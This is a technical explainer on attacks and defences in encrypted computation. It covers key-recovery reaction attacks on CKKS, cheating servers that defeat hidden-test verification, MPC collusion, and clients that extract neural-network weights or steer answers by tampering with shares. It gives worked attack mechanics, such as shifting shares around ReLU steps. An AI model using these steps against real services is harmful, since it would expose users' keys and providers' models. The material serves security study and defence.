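For this attack, the server needs the public encryption key and the evaluation keys, called "rotation keys", for the coefficient-to-slot step. Clients normally provide suitable rotation keys if the service uses bootstrapping. A simple application may provide only the keys for one fixed calculation, and the attack fails if those aren't enough for the coefficient-to-slot step. It could fail against a short computation such as heartbeat classification for this reason, depending on which keys the designers chose.

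The attack also requires the client to decrypt whatever the server sends, check the range of the result, and then do something the server can observe, for thousands of results under the same key. In the experiments, a program on the same computer acted as the client, so the running times include no waiting. At MOZAIK's rate of one result every ten seconds, 6,800 responses would take about 19 hours, and 109,000 would take almost 13 days. The 338 responses for the smallest sparse key would take less than an hour.

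Bian and colleagues attacked only keys they had generated themselves, not a running service. They informed the library maintainers before releasing their code. However, fixing the weakness is mostly up to developers who build applications with libraries like Lattigo, because the weakness is not a programming error in Lattigo.

### Earlier attacks on other schemes

Bian and colleagues trace the first reaction attack on FHE to Zhang, Plantard and Susilo in 2011. It targeted Gentry's original scheme and a related one based on integers, both of which published an encryption of every bit of the key. The server could send these encryptions to the client as if they were results. CKKS doesn't publish them, so the server has to make its own encryption of the key.

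*Ask and Thou Shall Receive* (Chaturvedi, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on BFV and BGV. According to Bian and colleagues, the attacker guesses each coefficient and the sign of the error and tests every guess on several samples, which takes about 22 requests per coefficient.

| Scheme | Entries in the key | Responses | Responses per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFHE (Chaturvedi and colleagues) | 630 | about 4,600 | 7.3 |
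| FHEW (Chaturvedi and colleagues) | 500 | about 7,400 | 14.7 |
| BFV and BGV (Chaturvedi and colleagues) | varies | varies | about 22 |
| CKKS (Bian and colleagues) | 4,096 | about 6,800 | 1.7 |
| CKKS (Bian and colleagues) | 65,536 | about 109,000 | 1.7 |

TFHE needs the fewest total responses of these schemes because its keys are short. The newer attack, by Bian and colleagues, is more efficient per key entry and harder to recognize. Several older attacks repeatedly send slightly different versions of one ciphertext, so a client that keeps a log could notice that part of it never changes. The newer attack adds fresh randomness to every request, so comparing ciphertexts does not reveal it.

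The server can even add its test to an honest result, so that the client receives the correct answer if the tested coefficient is 0. Cryptographers already knew that this kind of feedback is dangerous for encryption based on learning with errors, so Bian and colleagues do not consider the attack's existence surprising. They contribute a way to make it work for CKKS with almost the smallest possible number of responses.

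### Hiding the client's reaction

The most direct defence is for the client to behave the same way whether or not it accepts a result. Bian and colleagues recommend this first because it leaves the encrypted computation unchanged. This is fairly easy when a heart sensor sends readings on a fixed schedule. The patient's software can mark an implausible result as missing and wait for the next one, without telling the server.

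Hiding a bad result from the cloud is harder when a person needs that particular answer. A patient may call the provider's helpdesk, ask for a refund or stop using the service, any of which reveals that something went wrong. Software could routinely request every analysis twice, at twice the cost, but it would still have to hide the failure if both results were bad.

Some services can't hide the result from the server because the server has to act on it. *IND-CPAC*, by Chaturvedi, Chakraborty and colleagues, discusses an encrypted spam filter, where the mail server needs the result to either deliver or quarantine a message. The paper considers designs that let the server decrypt only this result, and shows that a malicious server could use that ability to recover the key in any of the practical exact schemes.

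Adding noise, the usual protection for decrypted CKKS results, doesn't help here. The server's test puts a 4 where the client allows at most 1, so the noise would have to be at least 3 to hide the difference. Noise that large would make the client reject honest results too.

### Limiting requests and changing keys

A client that can't hide how it reacts to the cloud's results can limit how many reactions the cloud sees. The attack on ordinary CKKS keys is easy to notice because about 60% of the results fail the client's check, so Bian and colleagues suggest monitoring the number of requests and the share of rejections for each key.

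A server could keep the rejection rate low, though, by spreading its tampering over time. Chaturvedi and colleagues imagine a bank that sends 100,000 queries a minute, of which the server tampers with ten. At most one result in 10,000 then fails, which the bank might attribute to ordinary faults. In their simulation of a small encrypted database, about 4,400 requests were enough to recover the key, which would take a little over seven hours at ten a minute.

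A fixed limit on the number of rejections per key is safer because more honest traffic doesn't allow more rejections. But the limit has to be low, because the client rejected only 306 to 323 results during each attack on TFHE, one for every non-zero entry of the key. The server learned the zeros from results that the client accepted. Bian and colleagues don't give a safe number for CKKS, and say only that the part of the key the server hasn't found must remain too large to calculate from the public key.

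A client that reaches its limit can switch to a fresh key, and what the server has learned about the old key does not help it recover the new one. In MOZAIK's FHE version, each switch would require uploading another 26 GiB of evaluation keys, which takes well over an hour at 48 megabits per second. Stored readings would remain encrypted under the old key, so the client would have to re-encrypt them before the server could analyse them together with new ones. In the meantime, the client could not safely keep reacting to results under the old key. Switching keys is therefore more practical as a response to a suspected attack than as a daily routine.

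### Checking results before decrypting them

A client could instead demand a proof that the server ran the agreed computation, and refuse to decrypt without one. The server could not produce a valid proof for the ciphertexts in these attacks. If checking the proof requires no secret, the server also learns nothing from a rejection, because it could have run the check itself. Bian and colleagues accept that recent proof systems for CKKS would stop their attack, but consider them too slow for most practical systems.

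Checks that need less computation can fail. *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* describes forgeries against schemes that rely on a secret value known only to the client. The attacker can build a forgery by computing on an encryption of that value, without ever learning the value itself. Chaturvedi and colleagues propose a different safeguard for TFHE and FHEW, based on hash trees. It lets the client repair some altered results itself and ask for a new computation only when the request would reveal nothing useful.

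Even a valid proof may not protect the client when the server supplies part of the input, as a model provider does. In an example from Viand and colleagues, a model layer multiplies the client's data by weights w₁ and then adds a constant w₂. A malicious provider can set w₁ to zero and choose any w₂, so that the result is w₂ whatever the client sent. The provider can still truthfully prove that it carried out the agreed multiplication and addition. It can also choose values so large that the error overflows, and watch whether the client complains. To prevent these attacks, the proof must also cover the provider's inputs, for instance by showing that they lie within agreed limits.

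## How can a client check that the answer was computed correctly?

A client can mix test inputs with known answers into its requests, or it can demand a mathematical proof that the server ran the agreed computation. Test inputs require little extra computing and expose a server that cheats often. A proof can expose even a single instance of cheating, but producing one usually takes at least ten times as much computing as the homomorphic operations. Clients have reason to check honest servers too, because a single hardware fault can ruin an encrypted result without anyone noticing.

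### Errors that nobody intends

Computers occasionally flip a bit by accident, for example because of cosmic radiation, heat or ageing parts. When this changes a result without causing a crash or an error message, engineers call it silent data corruption.

Rajagede and Solihin (2025), in *Reliability Analysis of Fully Homomorphic Encryption Systems Under Memory Faults*, tested how one flipped bit in memory affects an encrypted computation. They encrypted lists of 128 numbers with OpenFHE, flipped one random bit, ran a single operation such as an addition or a multiplication, and decrypted the result. In 10,000 such trials, using both the CKKS and BGV encryption schemes, every flip led to a wrong result. In CKKS, where the inputs were between 0 and 1, the typical error was about 10,000 after a multiplication and 10^19 after an addition. With parameters for deeper computations, it reached 10^79.

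In the toy scheme, some bit flips are harmless. For example, changing the 163 in (123, 163) to 162 still gives 3 after rounding. Real schemes store ciphertexts in a form produced by the number-theoretic transform (NTT), which makes multiplying polynomials faster. Converting back spreads an error in one number to every coefficient of the polynomial, so flipping even the lowest bit can corrupt the result.

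Neural networks normally tolerate small errors, but encryption removes this tolerance. Rajagede and Solihin tested a small network that sorts photographs into ten classes. After a single bit flip, the unencrypted version was still right about 90% of the time, while the encrypted version was right about 10% of the time, no better than guessing.

*On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (Mu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) studied faults in the processor's calculations instead of its memory. The researchers ran five basic CKKS operations 10,000 times each and flipped one bit per run. About 22% of the flips silently produced a wrong result, while the rest either left the result intact or caused a visible failure. The lower rate is plausible, since a processor often holds values that the program no longer needs. But when a result was wrong, typically every number in the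 decrypted list was far off.

An ordinary program might stop if it computed an implausible value, such as a pulse of 10^35, but a server working on encrypted data can't detect such errors. It has access only to ciphertexts, which look like random numbers whether the results are right or wrong.

Faults are also more likely under FHE because it uses more memory for longer. Rajagede and Solihin estimate that a memory fault is 100 million to a billion times more likely than in the same computation without encryption. That seems too high for most applications, because they compare a whole ciphertext, which can hold thousands of values, with a single byte of data. Both teams measured how much damage one fault does, but not how often faults occur on real servers.

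### Catching hardware faults

Many servers use error-correcting memory, which repairs single flipped bits and takes 12.5% more space. It is much less reliable against larger faults, and detected only 6% of cases when Rajagede and Solihin flipped three bits in the same 64-bit word. It also doesn't detect or correct errors in the processor's calculations.

A server can catch most silent errors by running each step twice and comparing the results. In tests by Mu and colleagues, this reduced their rate from around 20% to below 0.1% but roughly doubled the running time. Checksums worked almost as well and added 13 to 16% to the running time.

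These checksums work because many steps in FHE follow fixed linear formulas. Suppose a step turns two numbers, a and b, into a + 2b and a + 3b, modulo 5. Twice the first output plus four times the second then always equals a + b, modulo 5. With a = 3 and b = 4, the outputs are 1 and 0, and both sides equal 2. If a fault changes the 0 to a 1, the weighted sum of the outputs becomes 1 instead of 2, and this mismatch shows that the server has to repeat the step.

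The client can also check whether the decrypted result is plausible. Rajagede and Solihin found that this is effective and adds almost no overhead, since the errors are usually enormous. However, a client that rejects an implausible result and asks for another gives a malicious server the signal it needs for a reaction attack. Checksums don't help against such a server either, because it can skip them.

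### Test inputs with known answers

Homomorphic computation is expensive, so a server can save money by not doing it. *vFHE* (Knabenhans, Viand and colleagues, 2024) describes a server that skips the computation, encrypts a plausible answer under the client's public key and returns that instead. In MOZAIK, a server that always returned an encrypted "normal" would usually be right.

To catch a server that returns wrong answers, the client can mix in test readings whose correct answers it already knows. It can get those answers by running the model on a few examples itself or by asking someone it trusts.

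If the server falsifies 1% of its answers at random, each test has a 99% chance of coming back correct. The chance of at least one wrong answer in k tests is therefore

1 − 0.99^k

| Tests | Chance of catching the server |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 299 | 95% |
| 459 | 99% |

The same calculation applies to a server that uses a cheaper model, if that model gives a different answer for 1% of the inputs.

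Suppose one in 20 of a day's 8,640 readings is a test. If the server falsified 1% of its answers, the 432 tests would have a 98.7% chance of exposing it, but by the end of the day it would also have falsified about 82 real results. If it falsified only one answer all day, the chance of catching it would be 5%. To raise that to 95%, the client would have to send 19 tests for every real reading. Tests are therefore a good way to keep a commercial provider from cutting corners, but they offer one patient little protection from a single false result.

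The calculation also assumes that the server falsifies answers at random. A server that can't read its inputs can still compute on them, so it can make the falsification depend on their contents.

### Cheating only on some inputs

In 2025, *Cryptanalysis on Lightweight Verifiable Homomorphic Encryption* used this idea to break two schemes that rely on hidden tests. In one of them, vADDG, a server applies a secret function to a client's encrypted inputs. With the recommended settings, the client sends 11 copies of each of 105 inputs, adds 10 tests, and shuffles all 1,165 ciphertexts. The client accepts the answers only if the test answers are correct and all 11 copies of each input give the same result.

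The designers claimed 80-bit security, meaning that a cheating server should succeed about once in 2^80 attempts, which is roughly the chance of guessing which 10 of the 1,165 ciphertexts are the tests. But the server can cheat without guessing. Each input is a string of 128 encrypted bits, and the server can add the first bit of every input, still encrypted, to the corresponding answer. This leaves the answer correct if the bit is 0 and changes it in the same way for all 11 copies if the bit is 1.

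The client notices nothing if the first bit is 0 in all ten tests. This has probability (1/2)^10, or one in 1,024, so the scheme offers at most 10 bits of security instead of 80. Sending more copies would not help, because copies always change together. The client would need at least 80 tests. With 10 copies of each of 189 inputs, the whole computation would then be about 10.4 times as large as without checks.

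Veritas, the other scheme, hides tests inside a single ciphertext. In one version, the client fills half of a group of entries with copies of its message and the other half with test values, and keeps their positions secret. With four entries, the list might be (test 1, message, message, test 2). A cheating server can pick an entry and compare it with all the others under encryption. If it picked a copy of the message, the comparison produces an encrypted list (0, 1, 1, 0) that marks every copy. The server can then put false answers in the marked positions and correct ones elsewhere, without learning which positions are marked.

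With groups of 64 entries, an attack that tried one entry took 8.4 seconds and succeeded in 518 of 1,000 runs. Trying four entries raised the success rate to 93.4%. Trying 33 took about four minutes and guarantees success, since only 32 entries hold tests. A failed attempt leaves the correct answer in place, so the server risks nothing by trying. The comparison requires a key for moving entries by one place, which the server also needs for bootstrapping.

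Encrypting each entry under a separate key prevents the comparison. The server can still apply a random rule to each entry, which works if it selects the message but none of the tests. This succeeded in 0.8% of the runs, and the client would notice almost two thirds of the attempts. The risk of detection may deter a provider that fears exposure, but it would not stop an attacker that doesn't care about being caught.

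A heartbeat service could cheat in a similar way, for example by changing the result only for ventricular beats. The client can test for this by including many such beats, but it cannot anticipate every rule a saboteur might choose. Applying such a rule under encryption takes extra computation, so a provider that only wants to save money has little reason to do it.

### From a computation to a proof

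Verifiable FHE replaces the tests with a proof that covers the entire computation. The basic procedure has five steps:

1. The client and the server agree on a circuit, which is the exact sequence of operations on the ciphertexts.
2. The client encrypts its data and sends the ciphertexts to the server.
3. The server runs the circuit and keeps all the intermediate results.
4. It produces a proof that these intermediate results lead from the client's ciphertexts to the final one, following the circuit at every step.
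5. The client checks the proof and decrypts the result only if the proof is valid.

If the model's weights are secret, the server uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The provider can first publish a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them, and then prove that it used those weights to compute the answer.

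The client would gain nothing if checking the proof took as long as repeating the computation. Many proof systems avoid this by testing polynomials at random points. Suppose the server claims that (X + 2)·(X + 3) equals X² + 5X + 7. The client picks X = 10 and gets 12·13 = 156 on the left and 157 on the right, so the claim is false. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if the client picks one of p values at random, a false claim passes the test with probability at most d/p. For a polynomial of degree 8,192 and a 254-bit p, this probability is practically zero.

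The server must commit to its intermediate results before it learns the random point, or it could tailor a false claim to that point. In practice, both sides usually compute the point as a hash of these commitments, so the client doesn't have to take part while the server builds the proof.

### Proving from outside or under encryption

Such a proof can be combined with FHE in two ways. The server can compute the proof outside the encryption, showing that it performed the right operations on the ciphertexts. Or it can prove that the right operations were carried out on the underlying plaintexts. Because the server can't read the plaintexts, it has to compute this second kind of proof under encryption, and the client then decrypts the result and the proof together and checks them.

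Proving under encryption is usually faster for the server. If the model adds two heart readings, the proof only has to cover that addition, not the thousands of coefficients in the ciphertexts or the extra work FHE does to manage errors.

However, the client has to decrypt the result before it can check anything. A malicious server can therefore still mount a reaction attack by adding its test of the key to an honest result. The proof makes this attack easier, because the client's reaction to a failed proof is a clearer signal than its reaction to an implausible number.

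In *Practical SNARGs for Matrix Multiplications over Encrypted Data*, Tremblay Thibault, Walter and Zhang (2026) prove their computation from outside the encryption because, they say, a proof computed under encryption offers no stronger privacy than plain FHE. A proof from outside lets the client reject a manipulated ciphertext before decrypting it. Clients need this kind of proof if the server can see their reactions. If a client can hide its reaction, a proof under encryption may be enough to protect the answer.

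### Why homomorphic operations are hard to prove

Proving an FHE computation correct is difficult, first because FHE and most proof systems use different moduli. FHE works with polynomials whose coefficients wrap around at a modulus q, while most proof systems use numbers modulo a much larger prime, so the server has to prove every wrap-around separately.

In the toy scheme, encryption reduced 1163 modulo 1000 to 163. To prove such a step, the server supplies the quotient 1 and the remainder 163 and shows that 1163 = 1·1000 + 163. It must also show that the remainder is below 1000 and that the quotient lies within its own limits, because other pairs, such as the quotient 0 and the remainder 1163, satisfy the same equation.

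One way to do this is to write each number in binary and prove that every digit is 0 or 1. A coefficient can have about 60 binary digits, and a polynomial often has at least 8,192 coefficients, so proving one wrap-around for the whole polynomial takes about half a million conditions for the remainders alone. Knabenhans and colleagues postpone the wrap-around until several operations are complete. This reduces the total work for these steps by a factor of four for small circuits, or eight if the modulus is also split into two parts.

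Rounding causes the same problem, since it is also a division with a remainder. After a multiplication, CKKS rescales the ciphertext and converts it back to the original key, and neither step consists only of additions and multiplications. *Verifiable Computation for Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Schemes* lets the server supply the results of these steps, then checks them with equations and proofs that the numbers lie within limits. The paper also changes CKKS so that every step uses the same kind of polynomial. This makes multiplication about 18% slower, not counting the proof, but much easier to verify. The paper leaves open whether the method can handle bootstrapping efficiently.

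Bootstrapping is by far the hardest operation to prove because it combines many of these steps. Knabenhans and colleagues counted about 1.5 billion conditions for one bootstrapping in TFHE and 2.6 billion in FHEW. More than 70% of them come from the number-theoretic transform (NTT). Typical proof systems run out of memory before they reach that many conditions.

### What current proofs cost

*ZHE* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses proofs designed specifically for wrap-arounds and the NTT. The system generates these proofs outside the encryption to show that the server performed the homomorphic operations correctly. It works with CKKS and BGV and keeps the server's model secret. Producing a proof takes about 27 to 36 times as much computation as the operations themselves, two to three orders of magnitude less than with earlier systems. *ZHE* also reduces the time the client needs to check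 a proof.

This is still too slow for continuous heart monitoring. MOZAIK's FHE server takes about 20 seconds to compute on a single reading, excluding key loading. If the same ratio held, the proof would take 9 to 12 minutes. A full batch of 256 readings would need 72 to 95 minutes, or about 17 to 22 seconds per reading. A patient's sensor sends a reading every ten seconds, so one server could not keep up with even a single patient. The proof would be more practical for an occasional analysis that a doctor can wait for.

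*Laminate*, by contrast, computes the proof under encryption. Peshawaria, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested it on circuits with 2^34 (about 17 billion) additions and multiplications. In one version, the server did 21 to 33 times as much work in total as for FHE without a proof, and the proofs were 52 to 54 MB. In another, it did only 10 to 14 times as much, but the proofs were larger. In both, the client did much less work than it would have done running the computation itself, so outsourcing was worthwhile. Laminate supports BGV and BFV, so MOZAIK would have to replace CKKS with one of them to use it.

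Earlier versions of Laminate also had an error that let a server prove false results. Peshawaria and colleagues corrected it in May 2026, which made the proofs larger, and added a full implementation in October. Like the attacks on vADDG and Veritas, this error is a reason to be careful with new verification schemes, even those with a security proof.

But progress has been fast. *Lasagne* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) takes 6 to 12 minutes on one processor core to produce a 30 MB proof for a much smaller circuit of about a million operations. Two earlier systems took 2.27 and 9.26 hours for circuits of this size.

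Proofs take even less computation when they cover only one kind of operation. The system of Tremblay Thibault and colleagues multiplies a public matrix by an encrypted list of numbers, which is much of the work in a neural network. The server took 0.57 to 101.55 seconds to produce a proof of 183 to 250 kB, depending on the matrix. For large enough matrices, the client spent less time encrypting the input, checking the proof and decrypting the result than it would have spent multiplying the unencrypted numbers itself. The matrix has to be public, so the system doesn't suit a provider with a secret model. It also doesn't cover the non-linear steps between a network's layers.

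A faster alternative is to run the FHE program inside a TEE, a protected area of the server's hardware, and use attestation to confirm which program produced the result. Knabenhans and colleagues expect this to make realistic computations no more than ten times slower, and often only two to four times. The data stay encrypted inside the TEE, so someone who reads its memory learns nothing about them. The client can trust that the result is correct only as long as nobody can forge the attestation or tamper with the running program.

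### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that a particular ciphertext is the result of running a particular circuit on particular input ciphertexts. The client still has to make sure that these are the right ciphertexts. In MOZAIK, the sensor encrypts the reading but the patient's browser receives the result, so the sensor would have to give the browser a fingerprint of each ciphertext in a way the cloud cannot manipulate. Otherwise the storage operator could substitute yesterday's reading, and the server could give a valid proof that it had analysed that reading correctly.

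The circuit itself may also be unsuitable. If its designers underestimated how much the errors grow, the server can carry out every operation as agreed and still produce a ciphertext that decrypts to nonsense. Knabenhans and colleagues point out that this is difficult to rule out in practice. A proof that the server performed the homomorphic operations correctly would not reveal the problem.

A proof also does not improve the model or the data. Every heartbeat that MOZAIK's model misclassifies could still come with a valid proof, and so could the analysis of a reading from a loose electrode. A commitment to the weights prevents the provider from secretly switching models later, but a provider that trained its model on poor records, or built a hidden fault into it, can commit to those weights and prove that it computed every answer correctly. To learn whether the model is good, the client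 would need a separate proof of the model's accuracy on suitable test data, or an evaluation by someone it trusts.

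## What happens when computing parties collude or a client cheats?

A proof can show that a server computed the right answer, but not that it kept the data to itself. If enough servers in an MPC protocol collude, they can read everything without anyone else noticing. A single server that tampers with the computation is less dangerous, because the others can detect this and stop. Many private inference protocols would also let a dishonest client copy the provider's whole model.

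### Two servers out of three

In replicated sharing, the variant MOZAIK uses, each server holds two of the three shares. If the device again splits 7 modulo 16 into 5, 9 and 9, the first server gets 5 and 9, the second gets 9 and 9, and the third gets 9 and 5. The first server alone learns nothing about the secret, but if either of the others sends it the missing 9, it can add all three shares modulo 16 and recover the 7.

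The protocol's corruption threshold, which is one here, is the largest number of servers that can pool their shares without learning anything. If each server held only one share, the threshold would be two, but a single broken server would make the result unrecoverable. Protocols with the higher threshold also tend to need more computation.

The protocol cannot detect collusion. Two servers can follow every step, save their shares, and compare them a year later over a private channel. The third server receives the same messages it would get from honest partners, and the patient still gets a correct result.

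*Silent Guardians* (2026), which describes a two-server system for evaluating decision trees, notes that servers can jointly produce a zero-knowledge proof that would expose a false result even if they all colluded. But such a proof can't stop the servers from pooling their shares.

### Why would the servers not collude?

Designers usually give commercial reasons for assuming that computing parties won't collude. In *OnePath*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that two cloud companies would lose their customers' trust and much of their market share if anyone discovered that they had colluded. *Pura* (2025), a face-recognition system, calls collusion between competing providers "unrealistic". *MORSE* (2024) argues that a company that reveals its shares gives its rival evidence of a data leak, which the rival could use to bring a privacy case and win over the company's customers.

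This is a good reason not to be the first to propose collusion. But once both companies have exchanged shares, each has evidence against the other, and neither can use it without exposing itself. Like other arguments based on reputation, this one doesn't apply to an intruder who breaks into both servers.

*P²RAG* (2026) repeats a broader list of reasons why computing parties might not collude, which Microsoft researchers gave in 2011. Collusion may be physically infeasible, too expensive, illegal or bad for business, and attackers who break into different systems separately may be unable to coordinate.

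That last reason assumes that the servers don't share a weakness. Suppose an intruder has a 1% chance per year of getting into each of three servers. If the break-ins are independent, the chance that at least two servers are breached is about 0.03%. If all three run the same software, and someone has a 0.5% chance of finding a flaw that opens all of them, the risk rises to about 0.53%, almost 18 times as high.

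Shared hosting has a similar effect, since three companies that rent machines from one cloud provider all depend on that provider's administrators. If the servers are all in one country, its courts might order every operator to hand over its shares. A user judging a claim of non-collusion should therefore ask who hosts the machines, who writes and updates the software, and which courts have power over the operators, as well as whether the companies have different names.

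Some deployed systems separate the parties in other ways. According to *P²RAG*, the messaging app Signal uses protected hardware from different manufacturers for one of its services, so that it doesn't have to trust just one manufacturer. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase divides a computation between its own server and the user's device. Coinbase's approach seems more convincing than a promise from two companies not to collude, because the user controls one of the parties.

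*Pencil* (2024), a system for training models on several owners' data, also avoids outside servers. The model owner works with one data owner at a time, and the privacy guarantee holds even if other participants collude. However, Pencil requires everyone to follow the protocol, and the data owners' machines must do part of the work.

### Tags that expose a changed value

Many MPC protocols use a message authentication code to detect a server that tampers with its shares. Suppose the servers calculate modulo 101 and hold shares of a secret key, 17, which none of them knows. Every value has a tag equal to the value times the key, so the value 5 has the tag 85. The servers hold shares of both numbers.

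A server that adds 1 to its share of the value changes the 5 to a 6. The correct tag for 6 is 102, or 1 modulo 101, so the server also has to add the key, 17, to its share of the tag. It doesn't know the key and has a 1 in 101 chance of guessing it correctly. If it guesses 20, the tag becomes 105, or 4 modulo 101, which doesn't match.

The servers can check the tag without revealing the key. After they reveal the value, each server multiplies its share of the key by that value and subtracts its share of the tag. The results must add up to zero. Each server must commit to its result before seeing the others, because the last server to share its result could otherwise choose one that makes the sum zero.

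Unlike ordinary authentication codes, these tags allow legitimate computation on the tagged values. The value 3 has the tag 3·17 = 51, and 5 has the tag 5·17 = 85. Adding the tags gives 136, or 35 modulo 101, which is the correct tag for the sum 8 because 8·17 is also 136. The servers can multiply tagged values with Beaver's trick, provided the random numbers they prepared have tags too.

One chance in 101 is far too high for real use, because a server that could keep trying would have an even chance of success within 70 attempts. With a prime modulus of about 2^64, each attempt has roughly one chance in 18 quintillion of succeeding.

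Computers calculate fastest modulo a power of two, but this makes tags easier to forge. If a server working modulo 16 adds 8 to a value, it must change the tag by 8 times the key to avoid detection. That change is 0 if the key is even and 8 if it is odd, so the server can guess correctly half the time. *CRISP* (Fang, Zheng and Gu, 2026) describes an existing remedy, which is to calculate with s additional bits. This reduces the chance of successful cheating to 2^-s, or about one in a trillion for 40 bits.

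Tags don't prevent collusion. If the servers also use replicated sharing for the key, two of them can reconstruct it and forge any tag. If each server holds only one share of the key, the tags remain reliable as long as one server keeps its share secret.

### What happens after a failed check

MOZAIK's MPC version offers security with abort, which means that the honest servers stop after a failed check. One malicious server can therefore prevent the patient from ever getting a result. In some protocols, a cheating server can learn the result first and then stop before the others receive it. A MOZAIK server would gain little from this, because the result is encrypted under the patient's key.

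With a stronger guarantee, identifiable abort, the honest servers also learn which server cheated, so they can replace it and start again. A failed tag check shows that the shares don't add up to zero but not which share is wrong, so the protocol needs further evidence, such as signed messages, to identify the cheater.

With guaranteed output, the honest servers finish the computation despite the cheating. This is possible for every computation only if more than half of the servers are honest. Three servers can therefore achieve it against one cheater, though usually with extra overhead. That overhead is justified for a system that raises alarms about dangerous heart rhythms, but less so for a monthly report, which can be recomputed if the first attempt fails. The guarantee covers only the computing servers, so a storage operator that delivers the results could still withhold them.

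### How a client can copy the model

Some systems use only the client's device and the provider's server. The survey *From Models to Services* (2026) states that the client in such a system learns nothing about the model's weights, but this is true only if the client follows the protocol. Recent designs for Transformers, including *EncFormer* (2026), *SecDTD* (2026) and *SecMoE* (2026), still assume that it does.

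In *Muse*, Lehmkuhl, Mishra and colleagues (2021) showed what happens when a client cheats. They consider dishonest clients more likely than a dishonest server because there is only one server but many clients, who have different motives and can easily remain anonymous.

The attack uses the structure of neural networks, which alternate between linear layers (which contain the weights) and non-linear ones. A common non-linear step, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. In the attacked protocols, the client and the server each hold a share of the intermediate values after every layer. The client can change its share without the server detecting it, because an altered share looks as random as the original.

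Suppose a linear layer produces −3, split into a server share of 20 and a client share of −23. ReLU would normally turn −3 into 0. The client adds 100 to its share, so ReLU receives 97 and leaves it unchanged. The client then subtracts 100 from its share of the output, and the next layer receives −3, as if ReLU had not been applied.

If the client instead subtracts a large number before a ReLU step, every output becomes 0, and the client can then add any values it likes. If the last layer computes 4h₁ − 3h₂ + 2, the client first sets both inputs to 0 and gets the constant, 2. Setting only h₁ to 1 gives 6, so the first weight is 6 − 2 = 4. Setting only h₂ to 1 gives −1, so the second is −1 − 2 = −3. Once it knows the last layer, the client can work backwards through the others, letting values pass through the ReLU steps as before.

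With this attack, Lehmkuhl and colleagues recovered the exact weights instead of approximations, using 24 to 312 times fewer queries than the best attack that uses only ordinary queries. According to *SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022), the number of queries needed is the number of parameters divided by the number of outputs. For a network the size of MOZAIK's, with about 17,000 parameters and five outputs, that would be about 3,400 queries. MOZAIK is not exposed to this attack because its users never hold shares of intermediate values.

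*Muse*'s attack needs the model's exact scores, but a provider that returns only the most likely class isn't safe either. In Chen and Fan's attack, the client first finds an input for which two classes are tied, so any small change decides the answer. To measure a hidden value of 2.4, it subtracts some amount before ReLU and adds the same amount back afterwards. Subtracting 1 changes nothing, because 1.4 + 1 is 2.4. Subtracting 3 makes ReLU return 0, so the value becomes 3 and the tie breaks. By trying different amounts, the client finds that the tie breaks only when the amount exceeds 2.4. With enough such values, it can solve for the weights.

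On ResNet-18, an image classifier, the attack took fewer than 50 queries per parameter, with an average error below 0.03%. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so at 50 queries per parameter and one query per second, copying all of them would take about 17 years. Copying a model with 17,000 parameters would take ten days. The attack is a greater threat to small models, unless the attacker can run many queries in parallel.

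### Making the client keep to its shares

*Muse* also includes a defence that applies the same kind of tag to the client's shares. Only the server knows the key, so a client that shifts a share can't adjust the tag to match. Protecting against only malicious clients takes less work than protecting against both sides, and *Muse* was 13.4 to 21 times faster than earlier protocols that defended against malicious clients. But Fang and colleagues estimate that it requires about 15 times as much computation and communication as Delphi, the semi-honest protocol it extends. *SIMC* (2022), by Chandran, Gupta and colleagues, made the computation at least four times as efficient and cut communication by a factor of more than 28.

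*CRISP* reduces the overhead further by using CKKS's ability to encrypt complex numbers. It puts the value in the real part and the tag in the imaginary part, so the value 5 with its tag becomes 5 + 85i. One multiplication then updates both. For example, multiplying by a weight of 3 gives 15 + 255i, where the tag is still 17 times the value. For ReLU, each side receives a key that lets it calculate its own share of the output after a single exchange of messages. At the end, the server combines all the checks into one. If the combined check fails, the server withholds its last share, and the client gets no answer.

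Fang and colleagues compared *CRISP* with *SIMC* on two small image classifiers:

| Classifier and phase | SIMC | CRISP |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, preparation | 4.3 s, 266 MB | 1.5 s, 5 MB |
| Handwritten digits, query | 8.3 s, 174 MB | 4.7 s, 49 MB |
| Photographs, preparation | 32.8 s, 4,063 MB | 16.4 s, 78 MB |
| Photographs, query | 34.5 s, 2,244 MB | 22.4 s, 136 MB |

Accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points compared with the unencrypted models. The experiments used 32-bit numbers, so the figures may not include the extra bits that make the tags reliable. The keys for ReLU must come from a dealer that both sides trust, or from another protocol that is secure against cheating.

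Fang and colleagues also warn that *SIMC* can leak the inputs and outputs of intermediate layers if developers combine it with certain techniques for reusing encrypted circuits. In their experiment, they recovered one layer's weights almost exactly from these leaked values. *SIMC*'s security proof covers only the basic protocol, so the problem lies more in these optimizations than in the original design.

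Tags also don't stop a client that follows the protocol but chooses unusual inputs. Private inference often uses whole numbers that wrap around when they leave a fixed range. If the range is −50 to 49, 49 + 2 becomes −49. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses these jumps to recover all the parameters of networks with smooth activation functions, which are otherwise harder to attack.

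### Steering the answer

Some cheating clients want a particular answer more than a copy of the model. *RobPI* (Xue, Zheng and Lou, 2026) gives the example of an attacker who wants an encrypted face-recognition system to mistake them for an administrator. The attacker sends a photograph, then a slightly altered version, and compares the scores. The attacker keeps the change if it helps and otherwise tries the opposite change.

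On a standard set of small photographs, this produced the wrong answer the attacker wanted in 94% of cases, using about 200 queries on average. Every query is a properly encrypted image, so tags wouldn't catch the attack. Encryption helps the attacker, because the server can't detect that it is receiving hundreds of nearly identical photographs.

RobPI's server adds random noise to the encrypted scores. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the chance that it reverses the order of two scores that differ by A is

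½ − ½·erf(A / 2σ)

where erf is the error function, which statisticians use to calculate areas under a bell curve. With σ = 0.1, a difference of 0.02 between two queries appears reversed 44% of the time, so the attacker is almost guessing. An honest user's two highest scores usually differ by more than 0.5, and the noise reverses a difference of 0.5 only about once in 5,000 cases.

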